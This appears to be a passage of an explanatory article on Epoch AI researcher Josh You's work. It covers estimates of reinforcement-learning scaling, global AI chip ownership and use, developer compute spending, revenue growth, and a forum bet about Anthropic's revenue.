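It is not publicly known whether growth in RL compute has since slowed to fourfold a year. Total training compute has not risen smoothly. It fell with GPT-5, though in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI expected it to return to the trend.

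The possible slowdown in progress had not appeared by April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of model capabilities and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works best because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of machine learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress. The study was better at detecting acceleration than a recent slowdown, because most of the curves it fitted could only be straight or bend upwards. Even so, its results do not support the headlines of 2025.

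One reason may be that developers had other ways to improve their models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributed 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o, and reported that the company had since fixed its problems with pre-training. Better base models could then make up for slower growth in RL.

### The disagreement with Toby Ord

Ord and Josh You agreed that RL could not keep growing so fast, but disagreed about what it had achieved. A reasoning model usually writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. RL might improve each step, or mainly teach the model to use more steps well. The difference matters commercially because a developer pays for training once, but for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

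To separate the two effects, Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model he assumed was its base in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and used the plot to estimate its score at the base model's answer length. He attributed the improvement at equal length to RL itself and the rest to longer answers.

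| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Josh You's side of the argument is known mainly from Ord's account in an online discussion. According to Ord, Josh You had objected that the jump in answer length was a one-off and that further gains would come from expanding RL. Ord believed he had clear evidence against this. Ord's table is good evidence about the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, at one company. It can't show whether later steps would follow the same pattern, which is what Josh You disputed. Ord himself said that comparing generations of reasoning models was the more important work still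 to do.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* partly addressed this. From OpenAI's charts for o1, Ord calculated that making answers 100 times longer raised AIME scores from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised them only from 33% to 66%. Matching the larger gain would take about 10,000 times more RL. Comparing o1 and o3, he found that ten times more RL improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. This partly supports Josh You, because it means o3 did better than o1 at the same answer length. But the improvement took a lot of compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that the period when RL could be scaled up with little effect on total compute was nearly over.

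Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied to Ord in February 2026. Josh You did not write it, but it thanks him, Ord and others for comments. The reply accepted that many of the gains from RL come with longer answers, but disputed how long the extra cost would last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the saving was about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, but cautioned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

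The reply also questioned the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. In a separate, much smaller-scale study of RL methods, one algorithm's performance improved more than twice as fast as another's as compute increased. If OpenAI's methods have improved by as much since o1, more RL would now bring larger gains than Ord calculated.

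## Tracking who owns AI chips, who uses them and what they earn

Josh You's 2025 essays each estimated a single quantity from whatever figures he could find. In 2026 he worked mostly on three linked datasets covering the world's supply of AI chips. AI Chip Sales counts the chips the main designers have sold; The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported its release in January. AI Chip Owners, which Josh You and Venkat Somala launched on 6 April, breaks those chips down by the company that owns them. AI Chip Users, which Josh You launched on 9 September, estimates how much computing power five leading developers have available. He has also estimated what the developers spend on compute and how fast their revenue is growing.

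### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chip designers rarely say how many chips they have sold. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales dataset starts from the revenue each company reports to investors. Researchers split this revenue between types of chip, then divide each share by the average price of that type to get the number sold. They multiply that number by the chip's computing power relative to an H100.

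A record signed by Josh You in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts Nvidia's revenue into a chip count. In the third quarter of 2022, Nvidia earned about $2.58 billion from the A100, the predecessor of the H100. At $12,000 each, that is 215,200 chips. One A100 counts as 0.3153 of an H100, so the total is about 67,900 H100-equivalents, with a range of 52,000 to 88,000. Because the count depends on the price, a coding mistake that set Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 too high made the chip counts too low, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

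Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one TPUv7 has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, so if all the chips had been TPUv7s, they would have equaled about 1.84 million H100s. Somala and Josh You estimated the shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents. Rounding could explain some of the gap, but the shipments probably also included more powerful chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, in its fiscal third quarter.

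The unit compares chips by their maximum speed and ignores differences in memory and software, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. It can be misleading for inference. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Who owns the chips

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, so the ownership estimates depend mainly on how Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that about half of its data centre revenue comes from a few very large cloud and internet companies, but it doesn't give a figure for each one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners dataset uses analysts' estimates for those figures.

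For Microsoft, analysts at Bloomberg estimated 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and figures from the research firm Omdia implied 18%. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch AI assumed that hyperscalers bought nothing else from it. A 19% share of the total is therefore between 21% and 22% of data centre revenue, and Epoch AI used 21%. It then allowed for the discount of perhaps 5% to 10% that hyperscalers get. If they make up half the market, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to what the average price would suggest, is

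(1 − 0.5 × discount) ÷ (1 − discount),

which comes to 3% to 6% more chips.

These analyst estimates mostly cover 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025. To extend them, Epoch AI adjusted the shares until they agreed with Nvidia's quarterly statements and each company's capital spending. Meta's share, for example, rose from 11% to about 13%. Leaving it at 11% would have implied that Nvidia chips took up a smaller share of Meta's capital budget during an AI building boom. The adjustments are sensible but involve judgement, and the figure for Oracle is weaker than the rest because Epoch AI had only one analyst estimate for it.

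Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 497,000 chips running at the end of 2025, based on the company's statements about its chips and power capacity. At assumed rental prices and 80% utilisation, CoreWeave's growing fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to its reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI measures its uncertainty with the same kind of simulation as in the 2024 study of AI training. It publishes the median result and a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which owns more chips, because their totals can rise or fall together. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, all its large customers probably own more.

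On 7 April 2026, Luke Emberson, Josh You and Somala reported that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company. This was equivalent to roughly five million H100s, and most of it was in Google's own TPUs. A week later, they reported that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI started the comparison there because its TPU data only go back to 2023.

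The estimates for China are much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia chips sold there officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, so the illegal trade may have been larger than the legal one.

### Who uses the chips

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's compute, because Google also rents chips to customers and needs them for products such as search and advertising. New chips can also take months to go into service after a company buys them.

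Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) relies on indirect evidence such as electrical power and spending. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published its power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adjusts this figure slightly for rounding and for doubt about what it covers, giving a middle estimate of 1.95 GW.

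Newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt can run about 690 of them. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is worth about 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI added chips each year in the same proportions as Nvidia had recently sold them. The resulting mix provides about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.74 million for 1,950 megawatts.

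A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 384,000 from power capacity and 506,000 from spending.

To estimate how much computing power Google DeepMind used, Epoch AI started with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. It estimated that 69% of them were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. It based the 69% on typical installation delays. The 46% is much less certain because, although Google has said that its cloud business takes about half of its AI compute, DeepMind's share of each half is largely a guess.

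The table gives the estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | A power estimate by OpenAI |
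| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Data on its two main sites |

The documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000. The Anthropic estimate depends on a memo that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, wrote for investors. However, a total above a million is plausible, because Amazon data centres that Anthropic is known or thought to use account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere.

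In May 2026, before the dataset came out, Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, though he called these estimates more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data. The September figures fit that range. The medians for the three developers add up to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, 16 million of those were running, and the three developers used 22% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and their share was 30%.

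That share is likely to rise. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while Juniewicz and Josh You reported in October 2026 that newly sold computing power was growing only 2.5-fold a year. In the May article, Josh You pointed out that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep it quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thought this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. He didn't expect AI progress to stop if compute growth slowed, because chips would keep improving and developers could still train new models with the compute they had.

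### What developers spend on compute

The launch post for AI Chip Users also refers to a 2025 Epoch AI finding about how OpenAI used its compute. Most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development, which excludes inference, went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about equally between inference and research and development. If experiments still took most of the research and development half, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, compared with the 80% assumed in the 2024 study of limits on AI training.

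On 18 November 2026, Josh You reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Spending therefore rose about 92-fold in the roughly 3.1 years between the middle of 2023 and the middle of that quarter. This is about 4.3-fold a year (92^(1/3.1)), which supports his figure for Anthropic.

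Annual growth varied widely around the fourfold average. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If those reports cover the same costs as Josh You's figures, spending grew almost sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. Growth sped up again in 2026, with spending going from around $3 billion in the first quarter to a planned $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third.

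Anthropic's compute has probably grown less than its spending in 2026, because prices have risen. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. At the full rate, the payments are more than a third of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter. Josh You thought the price might include a large premium, and noted that the cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

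### The growth of AI revenue

In *An update on AI's most important number*, published on 27 August 2026, Josh You and Lynette Bye examined the revenue that helps to pay for this compute. They used run rates, which extend recent revenue to a full year, so a company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. By August 2026 it had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion, or 7.5-fold at an annual rate. Because the figures are combined, business that Anthropic takes from OpenAI does not count as growth.

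When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own cut as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that its rules would reduce Anthropic's run rate from $30 billion to $22 billion. If the same proportion applied at the end of July, Anthropic's $65 billion would be about $48 billion, still more than OpenAI's roughly $40 billion.

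Josh You and Bye gave two explanations for the faster growth in 2026 and didn't choose between them. It may be a temporary jump that came when AI coding agents became good enough for wide use, around the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue had grown more than tenfold after ChatGPT came out, then only threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open up new uses, in which case growth could continue as long as the models keep improving.

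Revenue growth may already have begun to slow in 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again, although Josh You and Bye warned that the dates and amounts were too uncertain to take this literally. They also calculated, "very naively", that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. They did not consider this a reasonable forecast, but used it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

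### The forum argument and the bet

Josh You had gone further in May, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion under the post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. He cited data on fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. Anthropic's growth had instead accelerated, and its run rate had more than tripled in one quarter to $30 billion. He said it would be "stupid" to project that pace over the whole year. Even so, he thought the growth was strongly suggestive, though not proof, that transformative AI was imminent. He also thought that, barring a major event such as an enormous catastrophe or a global moratorium, it had ruled out language models being just another advance like the internet or smartphones, whose leading companies earn about $1 trillion a year.

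"Ruled out" was too strong. Anthropic's run rate was then about $45 billion, and his article with Bye three months later still allowed that this might be the last major growth spurt. Very fast growth from a large base also has precedents. In *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously*, a participant answered a similar argument with two examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Zoom's revenue briefly doubled every quarter from a run rate of over $1 billion, and Moderna's grew 2.5-fold in one quarter from $7 billion, before growth at both companies collapsed.

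His main opponent in the May discussion was Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who thinks AI may be in an investment bubble. Bouchard objected that a trend is not evidence about the future unless someone can explain what causes it and why the cause will last. Anthropic's run rate had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy. Bouchard made the same point about Jersey Mike's, a sandwich chain whose sales had grown by about 15% a year. Bouchard said the chain's sales would exceed the US economy within 30 years if the trend continued, but nobody would conclude that it was about to invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

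Bouchard's arithmetic for the sandwich chain is wrong. At the chain's actual growth rate of 16% a year, its sales would rise from $4.2 billion to less than $400 billion in 30 years, and would take about 60 years to reach Bouchard's figure. The logical point still holds, but the comparison is weaker because Anthropic's trend would reach the size of the world economy in just over four years.

Josh You replied that he was not extrapolating indefinitely. His argument implicitly assumed that language models become more like AGI as they become more useful, and that revenue tracks their usefulness. A sandwich chain growing as fast as Anthropic at Anthropic's size would also be a sign of dramatic change, but not of AGI. If language models earned $10 trillion or $100 trillion a year and were still improving quickly, he would take that as strong evidence that they were AGI or close to it. Bouchard's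 objection would weaken as revenue approached those levels.

Bouchard thought that AI with narrow uses could also make a lot of money, and revenue alone can't show which kind of AI is earning it. Narrow uses would be a much less plausible explanation for $10 trillion in revenue than for $100 billion.

Bouchard then proposed a bet on the part they could test. Josh You would win if Anthropic's run rate is at least $200 billion by 1 June 2027, and Bouchard would win otherwise. The threshold continues the trend for one more year, since 300-fold growth in three years is about 6.7-fold a year, and 6.7 × $30 billion is about $200 billion. Josh You accepted for $20, to go to a charity the winner chooses, and added that revenue of $50 billion in the second quarter of 2027 should also count. He gave Anthropic about a 60% to 70% chance of exceeding the threshold. On 20 July 2026, Bouchard wrote that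 they were still finalising the details of the bet by email.

Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and would have to triple within ten months for Josh You to win. It had more than doubled in the previous four months.
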